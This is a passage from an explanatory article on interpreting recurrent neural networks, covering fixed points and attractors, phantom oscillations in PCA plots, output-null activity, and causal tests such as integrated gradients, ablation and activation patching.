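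A running total of each word's sentiment cannot handle "not good". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened only the next word and "not" affected the next four. The network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. It also had a line attractor, with one eigenvalue very close to 1. Near the states that followed each modifier, the analysis found additional activity patterns that were associated with that modifier and decayed faster. The line attractor stores the sentiment so far, while the faster patterns hold temporary context.

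### Sentences as paths towards intents

A line is not enough to represent more than two answers. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained small recurrent networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. They stacked the hidden states from all test sentences and counted how many components were needed to explain 95% of the variance. In one comparison of networks with 20 hidden units, the simple recurrent network and the GRU needed four components and the LSTM needed five. Earlier work on text classification had suggested six, one fewer than the number of classes.

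The hidden state starts at the same point for every sentence and moves outwards as the network reads. The final states form a separate cluster for each intent. The silhouette score measures this separation by comparing each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, and has a maximum of 1. The final states scored between 0.74 and 0.83, compared with about 0.5 for the states at all steps. The clusters also pointed in nearly the same directions as the readout vectors of their intents, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.93. This alignment is expected in an accurate classifier, because the readout picks the intent whose vector has the largest dot product with the final state.

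There are too few stable fixed points for each cluster to surround its own. A GRU with 16 hidden units had only three stable points for its seven intents, along with four saddles. Other networks had four or five stable points. Because a network gives its output right after the last word, its hidden state does not need to settle in the region where a sentence ends.

The same plots can help locate errors. In a second dataset, of questions about air travel, a single intent made up 74% of the examples. The network classified 93.7% of the test questions correctly but failed completely on questions about meals, which had six training examples. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues separately examined two possible causes of such failures. The final states of an intent may not form a distinct cluster, or they may form one but the readout vector is poorly aligned with it. In the second case, the hidden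 states separate the intent from the others, but the readout does not use that separation properly.

### Orbits sustained by noise

The zero-input search worked well for sentiment, but it can miss the main mechanism of a network that needs input to keep its hidden state moving. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) describes such a network. A hidden Markov model is a random process that switches between unobserved states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. In the paper's simplest version, one state emitted mostly the first of three symbols, the other emitted mostly the third, and the process had a 5% chance of switching at each step.

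The recurrent networks received only new random numbers at every step. Training adjusted their weights so that batches of their output sequences resembled batches from the hidden Markov model, without requiring them to match any particular sequence. The networks the researchers analysed had 150 hidden units and 100 random inputs, and they reproduced how often each symbol occurred and how often one symbol followed another.

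Without input, the activity always converged to a single stable fixed point, rather than to a different one for each state of the hidden Markov model. With random input, the hidden state moved around a closed orbit in one direction, and the orbit grew with the variance of the input. In the two-state case, the orbit had two slow regions, each associated with a different output, with fast passages between them.

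The researchers then examined local behavior by starting many short runs from the same state with different random inputs. Runs from a slow region spread out, and only some of them left it, while runs from a fast passage stayed close together whatever the inputs. The time at which the network leaves a slow region is therefore random, but the rest of the switch is nearly deterministic.

Six units stood out because their summed inputs were strongly negative in the slow regions, near zero at the exit and positive during a switch. The network's activation function sets negative sums to zero, so these units were silent in the slow regions and active during a switch. Torre and colleagues call them "kick neurons". They form two groups of three, one for each direction of switching. The units in each group excite one another and inhibit the other group. Two larger populations accumulate the random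 input and drive the kick neurons.

To test this account, the researchers ran the network from the same starting states with the same random numbers, with and without an intervention:

- Silencing the kick neurons trapped the state in its slow region, and so did removing the noise that reached them through the larger populations.
- Doubling either one made the state overshoot the opposite region.
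- Manipulating neurons outside those populations left the switching intact.

Because the runs used identical noise, any differences between them must come from the interventions. There is strong evidence that the kick neurons are necessary in the two-state network, for which the researchers report these tests in detail. It is less clear that the kick neurons act only as triggers, since silencing them also removed the eigenvalues associated with rotation and returned the network to a single fixed point.

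### Loops with no task behind them

The interventions confirm that the orbit in this network is a real loop. But smooth data with no other structure can also produce a loop in a plot of principal components.

The clearest case is a random walk, in which each state is the previous state plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that when the walk is long and has many more dimensions than steps, the coordinate on component $k$ after $t$ of $n$ steps is

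$$z_k(t) \propto \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \text{with a variance share of } \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

In a space with very many dimensions, random steps are almost at right angles to one another, so the squared distance between two points on a random walk is proportional to the number of steps between them. Every such walk therefore has nearly the same shape, and because PCA depends only on the distances between points, it gives nearly the same picture every time.

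The first component falls from its maximum to its minimum in half a cosine cycle, the second completes one full cycle, and the third completes one and a half. They account for 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. Plotting the first component against the second gives an arch, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. Plotting the second against the third gives a curve that crosses itself to form a loop. Both are Lissajous curves. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the plots closely matched the predicted curves.

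The arch is easy to misread in an event-related plot because it always turns at the middle of the window. If the event is also in the middle, it will seem to have made the state change course.

A hidden state usually has far fewer dimensions than the theorem assumes, but a random walk would still produce nearly the same cosine curves. If 50 units each followed an independent random walk, the first component's time course would typically correlate at about 0.99 with the half cosine, and the second's at about 0.97 with the full one. Hidden units also tend to return to a resting level, but Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that walks with a pull towards the origin still have wave-shaped components, although a strong pull spreads the variance over more of them.

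Small differences in timing have a similar effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains why, using neurons that all produce the same bump $z(t)$ with slightly different shifts $\tau_i$ and sizes $a_i$:

$$y_i(t) = a_i\, z(t + \tau_i) \approx a_i\, z(t) + a_i \tau_i\, z'(t)$$

A single signal now takes up two dimensions, one for the bump and one for its slope. The slope is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls, so plotting the two against each other gives a closed loop. For a bell-shaped bump with a standard deviation of 3 steps and timing shifts with a standard deviation of 1 step, the second component has about 5% of the variance. In brain data, such shifts can arise when researchers combine neurons from different sessions. Hidden units all come from the same run, but activity takes a step or more to spread through the recurrent weights,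 so some units respond later than others. In that case the loop reflects a real delay, but not necessarily an oscillation.

Shinn (2023) named these patterns "phantom oscillations". Dyer and Kording's commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), compares PCA of smooth signals to a low-pass filter, since both break a signal into slow waves. Very different datasets can therefore have similar components. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) lists the typical signs of phantom oscillations: each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance.

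These signs are a reason for further tests, not proof that a curve is meaningless. A comment on the forum post *the purposeful drunkard* points out that when a process develops in stages, the arch tends to turn at the midpoint of that development, even if this is far from the middle of the recording. A turn well away from the middle of the recording is therefore more interesting than one at the middle.

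### Checking a path

The simplest check for a phantom oscillation is to change the window's length. In a window half as long, a random walk's first component is again half a cosine cycle, so the apparent period also halves. A real oscillation with a period of 20 steps keeps that period and completes more turns in a longer window.

Another check uses surrogate data, artificial activity that is as smooth as the real activity but has no relation to the task. If a unit's successive values correlate at $\rho$, a simple surrogate with the same variance is

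$$s_t = \rho\, s_{t-1} + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise with a variance of 1 and $\sigma$ is the unit's standard deviation. The researcher generates such a series for every unit and runs the whole procedure on them, including any averaging. If the surrogates produce equally good loops, smoothness is a sufficient explanation. But independent surrogates also lack the correlations that hidden units have because of their common input. The real data can therefore easily have a larger share of variance in the first two components, and this alone says little about the task.

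To keep those correlations, one can break a long recording into its frequencies and shift the phase of each frequency by a random amount, using the same shift for all units. This preserves the components and their variance shares and changes only the timing of the path. If the real path lines up with the events much better than these surrogate paths, the alignment is unlikely to be due to chance.

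Shuffling has shown that some loops in brain data do not depend on how neurons respond together in each condition. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* randomly reassigned the experimental conditions separately for each neuron, which broke the pairing of neurons' responses within a condition, and the components still rotated.

An untrained network is a useful control for paths too. In the sentiment study, the states of untrained LSTMs spread over many more dimensions than those of trained ones, so training produced the low-dimensional path. But in a network that receives regular flashes, random weights may be enough to produce a loop with every flash.

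Held-out epochs are particularly useful for comparing conditions, because two average paths never coincide exactly. With 50 independent units, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 120 target and 600 nontarget epochs, noise alone would leave the two averages about 0.35 apart in the full space. Choosing the axes from the same epochs makes this gap more visible. As when choosing units, the researcher should compute the means and axes from half of the epochs and draw the average paths of the other half. This check does not remove loops caused by delays between units, because those delays repeat in every epoch.

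Finally, one can test whether the plotted components are sufficient for the task. Kitouni and colleagues did this in a non-recurrent network that predicts properties of atomic nuclei. They kept only the first few components of its activations, set the others to zero, and passed the result to the remaining layers. A fairly small number of components recovered most of the performance. In a recurrent network, the researcher would have to zero the other components at every step so that the discarded part of the state cannot re-enter through the recurrent weights. If performance drops sharply, the plot leaves out information required for the task. This can happen because the largest components are not always the ones that most affect the output.

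## How activity can follow an event without affecting the output

Hidden units can respond strongly and reliably to an event without affecting the network's output. Their responses may cancel out in the readout or fade before the network produces its output. They may also just repeat the input or be a by-product of something else the network does.

### Changes that cancel in the readout

Suppose a network has two hidden units and the readout $z = h_1 - h_2$, with weights (1, −1). An event raises the activity of both units from 0 to 3. Each unit's event-related average shows a large response, but the output stays at 3 − 3 = 0.

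The change (3, 3) lies in an output-null direction. For a readout matrix $B$, a change $\delta$ is output-null if

$$B\delta = 0, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad B(h + \delta) = Bh$$

A readout that turns $N$ units into $K$ outputs leaves at least $N-K$ independent null directions. In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, ten numbers summarising brain activity controlled a cursor's two-dimensional velocity, leaving eight null dimensions. If the readout matrix $B$ has the singular value decomposition $B = USV^\top$, the columns of $V$ whose singular values are zero span the null dimensions.

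With 50 hidden units and one output, 49 of the 50 dimensions are null. If a change is in a random direction, on average a fiftieth of its squared length lies along the readout direction. Classifiers that use a softmax to convert scores into probabilities usually have one more null direction, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

The idea helped explain why the muscles stay still even though neurons in the motor cortex are active well before a movement begins. In *Cortical activity in the null space* (2014), Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues found that while a monkey prepared to move, the changes in motor cortex activity cancelled out in the weighted sums that predict muscle activity.

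In the two-unit example, each unit affects the output on its own. Raising $h_1$ alone by 1, for instance, raises the output by 1. Inspecting the readout weights one at a time therefore won't reveal the cancellation. For a network that answers at every step, the researcher can multiply each unit's difference curve by its readout weight and add the results to get the average difference in the output score at each lag.

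### A null direction now may matter later

In a recurrent network, a change that has no effect on the output now can still affect it later. If the update is linear, with recurrent weights $W$ and readout weights $w$, a change $\delta$ in the state alters the output $k$ steps later by

$$\Delta z_k = w^\top W^k \delta$$

If the change in activity is output-null at the time of the event, the output is unchanged at that time ($\Delta z_0 = 0$), but it can still change later. The table shows three versions of the two-unit network, all with the readout (1, −1).

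| Change at the event | Recurrence | Output change after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | Both units keep 80% of their value at each step | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| (3, 3) | The first unit keeps 80%, the second 20% | 0, 1.80, 1.80, 1.51 |
| (3, 0) | Each new value is the mean of the two old ones | 3, 0, 0, 0 |

In the second row, the units start equal but decay at different rates, so the cancellation fails after one step. In the third row, the event affects the output immediately but not afterward, although both units stay at 1.5 indefinitely. A probe could decode the event from that activity at any later time.

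In a linear network of $N$ units, a change is null at every later step if $\Delta z_k$ is zero for every $k$ from 0 to $N-1$. If the output is read only at the last step, only the value of $\Delta z_k$ at that step matters. In a nonlinear network, the product of the update derivatives replaces $W^k$ for small changes. These derivatives depend on the state and the input, so a direction can be null on one sequence and not on another.

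Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin (2021), in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, distinguish immediate from prospective effects on the output. Their model of the motor cortex has 200 neurons and controls the torques at two joints of an arm. They chose the readout so that the starting states for the eight reaches produce no torque. Each starting state therefore has no immediate effect on the output, but it determines the entire movement that follows.

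They then made small changes of equal size to the starting state. Some altered the movement. Others altered later neural activity, but in ways that cancelled in the readout. A third kind died out quickly and barely affected even the neural activity. To rank directions by their prospective effect, Kao and colleagues used a matrix called the observability Gramian. Its equivalent for a network with discrete steps is

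$$Q = \sum_{k \ge 0} (W^k)^\top w\, w^\top W^k, \qquad \delta^\top Q\, \delta = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\Delta z_k)^2$$

The eigenvectors of $Q$ with large eigenvalues are the directions that most affect the output over time. The model had about eight such directions but only two outputs, so looking at the readout alone would miss most of them. The analysis treats the network as linear, which was a good approximation for this model because few of its neurons fell silent.

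An initially null direction can even be the best place to store information. Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding in the prefrontal cortex*, trained recurrent networks to remember which of six cues had appeared. They searched for the activity pattern at the start of the delay that made the cue easiest to decode at the end of the delay. The best starting pattern was nearly at right angles to the patterns that later held the memory. Forcing the starting activity to resemble the later patterns made the memory worse, while forcing it to be at right angles to them did not.

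The best starting activity for producing a later memory can differ from that memory because some units drive others. If unit 2 strongly excites unit 1, an early push to unit 2 can eventually raise unit 1 more than a direct push would. In networks with symmetric connections, where the two units in each pair influence each other equally, the best starting activity instead resembled the later memory. In networks without this symmetry constraint, a decoder trained on late activity performed poorly on early activity. Someone who projected the early response onto that decoder's weights might wrongly conclude that the cue had not affected the network.

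### Responses that fade before the answer

Suppose a network produces its output at step 32, and a change in a unit's activity shrinks by a fifth at each step. If an event raises the unit's activity by 1 at step 10, $0.8^{22}$, or about 0.007, of that increase remains at step 32. A barely visible increase of 0.05 at step 30 leaves $0.05 \times 0.8^2 = 0.032$, more than four times as much.

Movements along different directions in the state can fade at different rates. Suppose an event moves the state by 1 along a direction that keeps 80% of a movement per step, and by 0.1 along one that keeps 99%. The first movement dominates a plot of the response, but after 22 steps the second is about eleven times larger, at 0.080 against 0.007. In an LSTM, fading can also be abrupt, because a single forget-gate value near 0 erases almost everything the cell held.

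*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) analyses recurrent networks whose computation depends only on a few weighted sums of the units' activity. If two states have the same sums, any other difference between them decays exponentially and does not affect the computation. Activity that doesn't contribute to these sums can still carry redundant information about them. For example, a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero may follow a running total that other units maintain. A probe could read the total from this unit, even though the unit does not affect the network's output.

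### Echoes of the input

Even a network with random weights responds to events, so an untrained network is a useful control. With 50 units and random input weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, an input pulse of 1 moves the state by about 0.7, but typically by only about 0.1 along any one direction chosen independently of those weights, such as a random readout. The event is therefore much easier to see in the full state than in the output.

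Echo state networks deliberately use such responses. The input passes through a randomly initialised network, and training adjusts only a model that reads the resulting activity (*Analyzing analytical methods*, 2020). The paper also notes that researchers have decoded substantial linguistic information from untrained recurrent networks.

Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, tested whether training removes responses that the task does not need. They used networks of 50 units. Each trial showed a colour and then added a shape that was either thick or thin. The combination of colour and shape determined whether a reward followed, but thickness had no effect on it. The researchers varied the noise inside the networks during training and the strength of a penalty on the networks' activity.

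With little noise and a weak penalty, a linear decoder could read the irrelevant thickness with high accuracy after training. Increasing either one made thickness harder to decode, but accuracy never fell all the way to chance. The networks did the task about equally well whether thickness was easy or hard to decode.

The starting weights also mattered. When the input weights started large and random, all the features were decodable at ceiling before training, and training made no significant difference to decoding while the stimuli were visible. Decoding of the thickness stayed near chance when those weights started at zero. Many practical networks learn without internal noise or a penalty on activity, so activity that follows an event without affecting the output probably persists after training in them too.

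### Activity that supports other computations

A response may also contribute to an output other than the one under study, or help keep the network's activity stable. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) show in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* how stability can shape most of what appears in a plot of principal components.

They trained networks on a cycling task. A brief pulse told the network which way to turn, and its two outputs then had to trace a circle clockwise or anticlockwise. Two networks learned the task but solved it differently:

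| | Small initial readout weights | Large initial readout weights |
|---|---|---|
| Components that hold 90% of the variance | 4 | 5 |
| $R^2$ of the output rebuilt from the two largest components | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Components needed for an $R^2$ above 0.9 | 2 | 8 |

Here $R^2$ is the share of the output's variance that the reconstruction explains. The researchers call the first network aligned, because its largest components point in nearly the same directions as the readout, and the second oblique. In the aligned network, the path of the two largest components turned in opposite directions for the two commands, as the output did. In the oblique network, the path turned the same way for both commands, and only smaller components contained the movement that produced the correct output.

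The initial size of the readout weights matters because the output depends on the sizes of both the weights and the state, and on the angle between them:

$$z(t) = \rho(t)\, \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert h_t \rVert$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine of that angle. The two networks had 256 units. If each unit's activity is around 1 in size, the state has a length of about 16. The small readout vectors started with a length of about 1/16, so an output of size 1 requires a $\rho$ of about 1, which means that the state must point almost directly along the readout. The large ones started with a length of about 1, so a $\rho$ of about 0.06 is enough, roughly what two random directions would have. Any closer alignment would make the output too large. Training can change the readout weights, but when the researchers trained all the weights on five tasks, the gap between small and large remained.

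A network with large readout weights could instead keep its task-related activity very small. Schuessler and colleagues found such solutions when they trained without noise, but these were unstable. Adding noise during training led to large, self-sustaining activity that small disturbances could not disrupt. With large readout weights, that activity had to be nearly output-null. Training also created negative feedback that suppressed noise along the readout.

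Standard software uses large readout weights by default, but many networks are trained without internal noise, and these may be neither aligned nor oblique. In one noise-free example, activity during the trained interval changed little from before training. An event-related average from such a network would mostly show activity that the initial random weights already produced.

The large components of an oblique network help sustain its cycle, even though the readout barely depends on them directly. The researchers pushed the state of both cycling networks, one aligned and one oblique, at a single moment and let them continue. In both, a push along the largest component shifted the timing of the later output. A push along the readout also had a lasting effect in the aligned network, but in the oblique network it caused a large immediate error that soon disappeared.

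Oblique networks trained on the same task also differed more from one another than aligned ones did. A prominent response in one oblique network may therefore be absent from another, even if both perform equally well. Before interpreting a plot of the largest components, a researcher can reconstruct the output from those components and report the $R^2$. A low value means the plot leaves out most of what determines the current output.

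### Decodable but unused, and the reverse

Two recent experiments tested directly whether models use the information that probes find in them. Both studied transformers, which are not recurrent. A transformer passes a vector for each part of its input through a series of layers, so information moves between layers and positions instead of from one time step to the next. The experiments show that a probe can decode information that the model does not use, but they do not show how often this happens in recurrent networks.

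The counting model in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* has a vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector for the whole image. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary vector with over 90% accuracy. But replacing that vector with one from an image with a different count changed the answer only when the replacement was made in the final layers. In earlier layers, the model may still have been writing new information into the vector, although the paper calls this explanation preliminary.

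The researchers also studied the opposite mismatch, in which activity affects the output but probes can't decode the information it carries. They took the vector at one object's position in an image with two objects and copied it to the same position in an image that contained only that object. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, although the object was identical in both images. The vector must have carried some information about the second object that the probes largely missed. "Used but not decodable" means that a particular probe failed, because if copying activity changes the answer, the activity must differ between the two inputs, and a more flexible probe might detect the difference.

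In the second experiment, Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The position $D$ counts from the right, starting at 0, and the answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the answer is 15. The formula suggests calculating the power $B^D$, then the quotient, then the remainder. Linear probes recovered the power with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and the quotient with 0.96 from the vector at the position of $D$, while a linear regression on $N$, $B$ and $D$ gave only 0.25 and 0.50. These results seemed to confirm the staged calculation, but both quantities were already substantially decodable before training.

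Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions received from the position of $D$ with the corresponding activity from another prompt. Changing $N$ or $B$ in the other prompt never changed the answer, although it should have if the output used the quotient from that position. When only $D$ differed, 99.84% of the answers switched to the other prompt's answer. The output positions were therefore getting the value of $D$ from that position, not the quotient.

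The test covers only this route through the model. A wider search found a small set of connections that had 93.4% accuracy, compared with 99.83% for the full model. In that set, $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the output positions mostly by separate routes and combined there. This makes it less likely that the model calculates in stages elsewhere, but does not rule it out, because other sets might also be sufficient.

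A correct probe on a wrong answer is weaker evidence of unused information than it seems, because the information can change the answer scores without changing which one is highest. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample. Let the correct label $Z$ be 0 or 1, let the hidden state equal $Z$, and let the scores for answers 0 and 1 be 0 and $Z-2$. The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0. A probe on the hidden state is right every time, including when the model is wrong. But $Z$ can also be read from the second score, which is −2 when $Z=0$ and −1 when $Z=1$.

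The same can happen with an event in a recurrent network. If a network says "yes" when its score exceeds 0, an event that raises the score from −2 to −1 changes the score but not the decision. A researcher therefore needs to specify whether "the output" means the score or the decision. Comparing probes on the hidden state with probes on the scores can help show whether information was lost between them. Ravulapalli and Chadha made this comparison for the errors of a language model late in its training and detected no advantage for the hidden state. The test was small, with 193 errors and 20 training examples for each possible answer, so it could have missed a difference.

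### From causal relevance to causal role

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often move from an observation to an explanation without separate evidence for each step. Even if an intervention shows that a component is relevant to behaviour, it does not show what the component does. To establish that, researchers need to state what operation the component might perform and find an intervention for which competing explanations predict different results.

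Interventions can mislead about how much a component contributes. Temporarily silencing one song area in zebra finches disrupts singing immediately, while permanent damage to the same area causes only a passing deficit. The sudden silencing also disturbs the areas downstream, so its effect does not isolate what the area itself contributes. The reverse can happen in language models, where later components partly compensate for a missing one and make it look less important than it was.

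Hu and colleagues also recommend treating the choice of what to study, such as a single unit or a whole population, as a hypothesis. Their argument is methodological and builds on earlier findings, so it doesn't show that following the advice produces better explanations. But the two-unit network with readout weights (1, −1) shows why the choice matters. After the event, both units are at 3 and the output is 0. Setting both units back to 0 leaves the output at 0, so their joint response to the event had no effect on the output at that step. Setting only the first unit back to 0 changes the output to −3. Because that unit also responds to the event, someone studying it alone could mistakenly conclude that it signals the event to the output.

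## Testing whether the output depends on the activity

A researcher who has found a reliable response still has to test whether the output would be different without it. Gradients give a quick estimate for every unit at every step. Changing the activity and running the network again takes longer, but it measures the effect directly.

A very small network is enough to try most of the tests. It has two hidden units, A and B. Both rest at 0, jump to 1 when a target appears, and then keep 90% of their value at each step. Five steps after the target, the network gives the probability $p$ that a target occurred:

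$$p = \sigma(z), \qquad z = 20\,(h_A + h_B) - 6$$

Here $z$ is the log odds, the score that $\sigma$ turns into a probability. By the time of the answer, both units have fallen to 0.59, so $z$ is 17.6 and $p$ is almost exactly 1. Without a target, $z$ is −6 and $p$ is 0.002.

### From readout weights to contributions

The test that takes the least compute multiplies a unit's response by its readout weight. For unit A at the answering step, this gives 20 × 0.59 = 11.8, the exact amount the response adds to the log odds. The product leaves out any effect the unit has through other units or at later steps.

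A gradient includes those routes. The simplest estimate of the contribution of unit $j$ at step $t$ to an output $y$ is activation times gradient:

$$c_{j,t} = h_{j,t}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{j,t}}$$

One backward pass through the network gives this value for every unit and step. But a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it can be very misleading when the output is saturated. After a target, $p$ is so close to 1 that a tiny change in unit A barely affects it. Activation times gradient then gives each unit a contribution to $p$ of less than a millionth, although $p$ would be 0.002 without the two responses. Using $z$ as the output solves the problem here and gives 11.8 for each unit. This would not help if a unit inside the network were saturated, such as a tanh unit with an activation close to 1.

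Integrated gradients handles saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline state $h'$ to the actual state $h$:

$$c_j = (h_j - h'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\big(h' + \alpha(h-h')\big)\,d\alpha, \qquad \sum_j c_j = y(h) - y(h')$$

The second equation is a property called completeness, which means that the contributions of all the units add up to the difference that the whole state makes. With the resting state as the baseline, units A and B each contribute 0.499 to $p$. For an event, the average state at the same lag after nontargets is a sensible baseline. Software approximates the integral with a limited number of points, and we can check whether it used enough points by comparing the sum of the contributions with the true difference.

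Although unit A's contribution is 0.499, removing it would lower $p$ by only 0.003, because unit B alone is enough to keep the probability high.

### Effects now and effects later

Unrolling a recurrent network means writing it as a long feedforward network with one copy of the units for each step. If the network answers at every step with $y_t = w \cdot h_t$, a small change in the state affects the sum of all outputs from step $t$ onwards at a rate of

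$$g_t = w + J_{t+1}^\top\, g_{t+1}$$

where $J_{t+1}$ maps a change in the state at step $t$ to the resulting change at the next step. The readout weights $w$ give the direct effect, and the other term collects everything that passes through later steps. If the small network gave its log odds at every step, a jump of 1 in unit A would add 20 immediately and another 73.7 over the following five steps. Its readout weight alone would reveal about a fifth of the total.

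An intervention can also separate the two effects. The researcher passes the changed value to either the readout or the recurrent input, and passes the original value to the other.

Contributions at different steps should not be added together. At the target step in the small network, units A and B together contribute 23.6 to the final log odds. They contribute the same amount at each of the next five steps, because each step passes the same signal to the next. Adding up all six steps would count that signal six times.

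*Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) splits the influence of a subject's grammatical number on the verb into paths through particular units and gates of the unrolled network. Unlike a single total for each unit, this can show whether a signal travels through a cell's memory or through other units.

### Active units that lower the output

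Contributions can reveal patterns that activations do not. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) computed both for ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 50,000 images. The network's layers consist of channels, each of which applies one feature detector at every position in the image. The researchers computed contributions using integrated gradients with ten points, then summed them within each channel.

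Contributions in this network can be negative even though activations cannot, so a highly active channel may lower the score of the class in question. Contributions were also concentrated in fewer channels than activations at every layer, which means that much of the activity contributed little to the network's decision.

The researchers then trained a second, small network to find groups of channels that contribute together, and tested the groups by ablation. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the groups most closely linked to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy for that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, eliminating the target class took fewer removals when channels were chosen by their contributions than by their activations. Because the ablations did not rely on gradients, this is good evidence that contributions carry more information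 about cause and effect than activations do.

They also applied the method to models of the retina, in which different groups of units drove the output at different times, and to an image transformer, where the ablations worked less well. None of these networks was recurrent. In a recurrent network, the grouping would also have to account for the same signal reappearing at many time steps.

### What to put in place of the activity

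Ablation requires a replacement value, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a unit rests at 0.5, rises to 0.8 after targets only, and has a readout weight of 4. Setting its activity to zero lowers the score by 3.2 on target trials and by 2.0 on nontarget trials. Only the difference of 1.2 comes from the response to the target. The other 2.0 comes from removing the resting level, which could flip decisions on every kind of trial. If a fifth of the trials contain targets, the unit's overall mean is 0.56. Replacing its activity with this mean lowers the score by 0.96 on target trials and raises it by 0.24 on nontarget trials. The difference is again 1.2, but the scores change much less.

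Resting levels can strongly affect how a recurrent network behaves. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms. In one of the mechanisms they found, the units' mean activity shifted, which changed how strongly the units drove one another and so changed the frequency of the oscillation. Zeroing a unit in such a network could disturb the rhythm even if the unit's response to the switching signal had no effect.

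A mean taken separately at each lag preserves the time course that all events share and removes only the differences between trials. Substituting activity from another trial keeps the values realistic but also inserts that trial's information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls the effect of such misleading values "spoofing" and separates it from the loss of information by searching for the constant that harms performance least. If a random replacement value does more damage than this constant, the excess is entirely due to spoofing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a reduced model needed more components to perform well when the missing ones were replaced with zeros rather than means.

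### Holding, copying and adding a response

Ablating a unit for the whole sequence removes everything it does. To test one response, the researcher can clamp the unit only while the response lasts, holding it at its usual value for nontargets. Clamping the unit for the same length of time at another point in the sequence is a useful control.

In an LSTM, the cell state needs to be clamped along with the hidden output. Otherwise, the cell state can restore the response as soon as the clamp ends. Clamping also reveals little about when a stored signal matters. In the small network, for example, setting both units to 0 for a single step anywhere between the target and the answer erases the detection, because nothing can restore the lost value.

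Activation patching tests whether a unit's activity from a target trial can produce the target output in a nontarget trial. The researcher runs a target trial and a matching nontarget trial, then repeats the nontarget trial, replacing the unit's values during the response with those from the target trial. To check the code, the researcher can copy the entire state at one step, including any cell state. If both trials have the same inputs after that step, the later outputs must match the target trial's exactly.

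Without a matching trial, one can take the unit's average response to targets and insert it at moments when no event occurred. Adding the response at every step gives the wrong values if the unit has a memory. Unit A, for example, keeps 90% of its activity from one step to the next, and its response over the first three steps is 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Adding these amounts in turn brings the unit to 2.43 at the third step, three times the correct value. Setting the unit to its resting level plus the response at each step avoids this.

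| Intervention | What a changed output supports | What an unchanged output supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating the unit throughout | The output depends on the unit, but perhaps not on its response to the event | The network can manage without the unit, perhaps because another carries the same signal |
| Clamping it during the response | The output depends on its activity in that window | The network can manage without that activity, or had already copied the signal elsewhere |
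| Patching a target response into a nontarget trial | The response is enough to move the output in that trial | The response is not enough by itself, but it may still be necessary |
| Inserting the response where no event occurred | The response is enough in many ordinary contexts | The response has no effect, or needs other activity that comes with a real event |

Ablation and patching can give opposite answers for the same unit. Patching unit A's response into a nontarget trial raises $p$ from 0.002 to 0.997, while ablating unit A in a target trial changes almost nothing. A second network could have identical event-related averages but an offset of −18 instead of −6 in the formula for $z$. Two responses together would still produce a $p$ of 0.996, but one alone would give 0.002. Ablating either unit would then remove the detection, and patching in either unit's response alone would not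 produce one.

Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, changed the activity of a recurrent agent to see how its behaviour would change. The agent moves along a track and earns a reward by stopping in a particular zone, which it often has to find without a cue. The first two principal components of its activity followed its location. When they held these components at values typical of places far from the zone, the agent never stopped. When they held them at values typical of the zone or just before it, the agent stopped all along the track. General damage to the network could explain why the agent never stopped in the first case, but it is a poor explanation for the two opposite results.

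*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports another paired test. Agents that started with no knowledge of their surroundings typically took about 250 steps to settle on a solution. Agents that started from a hidden state taken from a successful run took about 50. They still took about 50 when the researchers randomised all of that state except a few dimensions they thought important, but randomising only those dimensions brought the time back to about 250. The navigation information therefore seems to lie almost entirely in those dimensions.

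### When another unit carries the same signal

The most common reason for a misleading null result is redundancy. In the small network with its original offset, setting units to zero in a target trial gives:

| Units ablated | Log odds $z$ | Probability $p$ |
|---|---|---|
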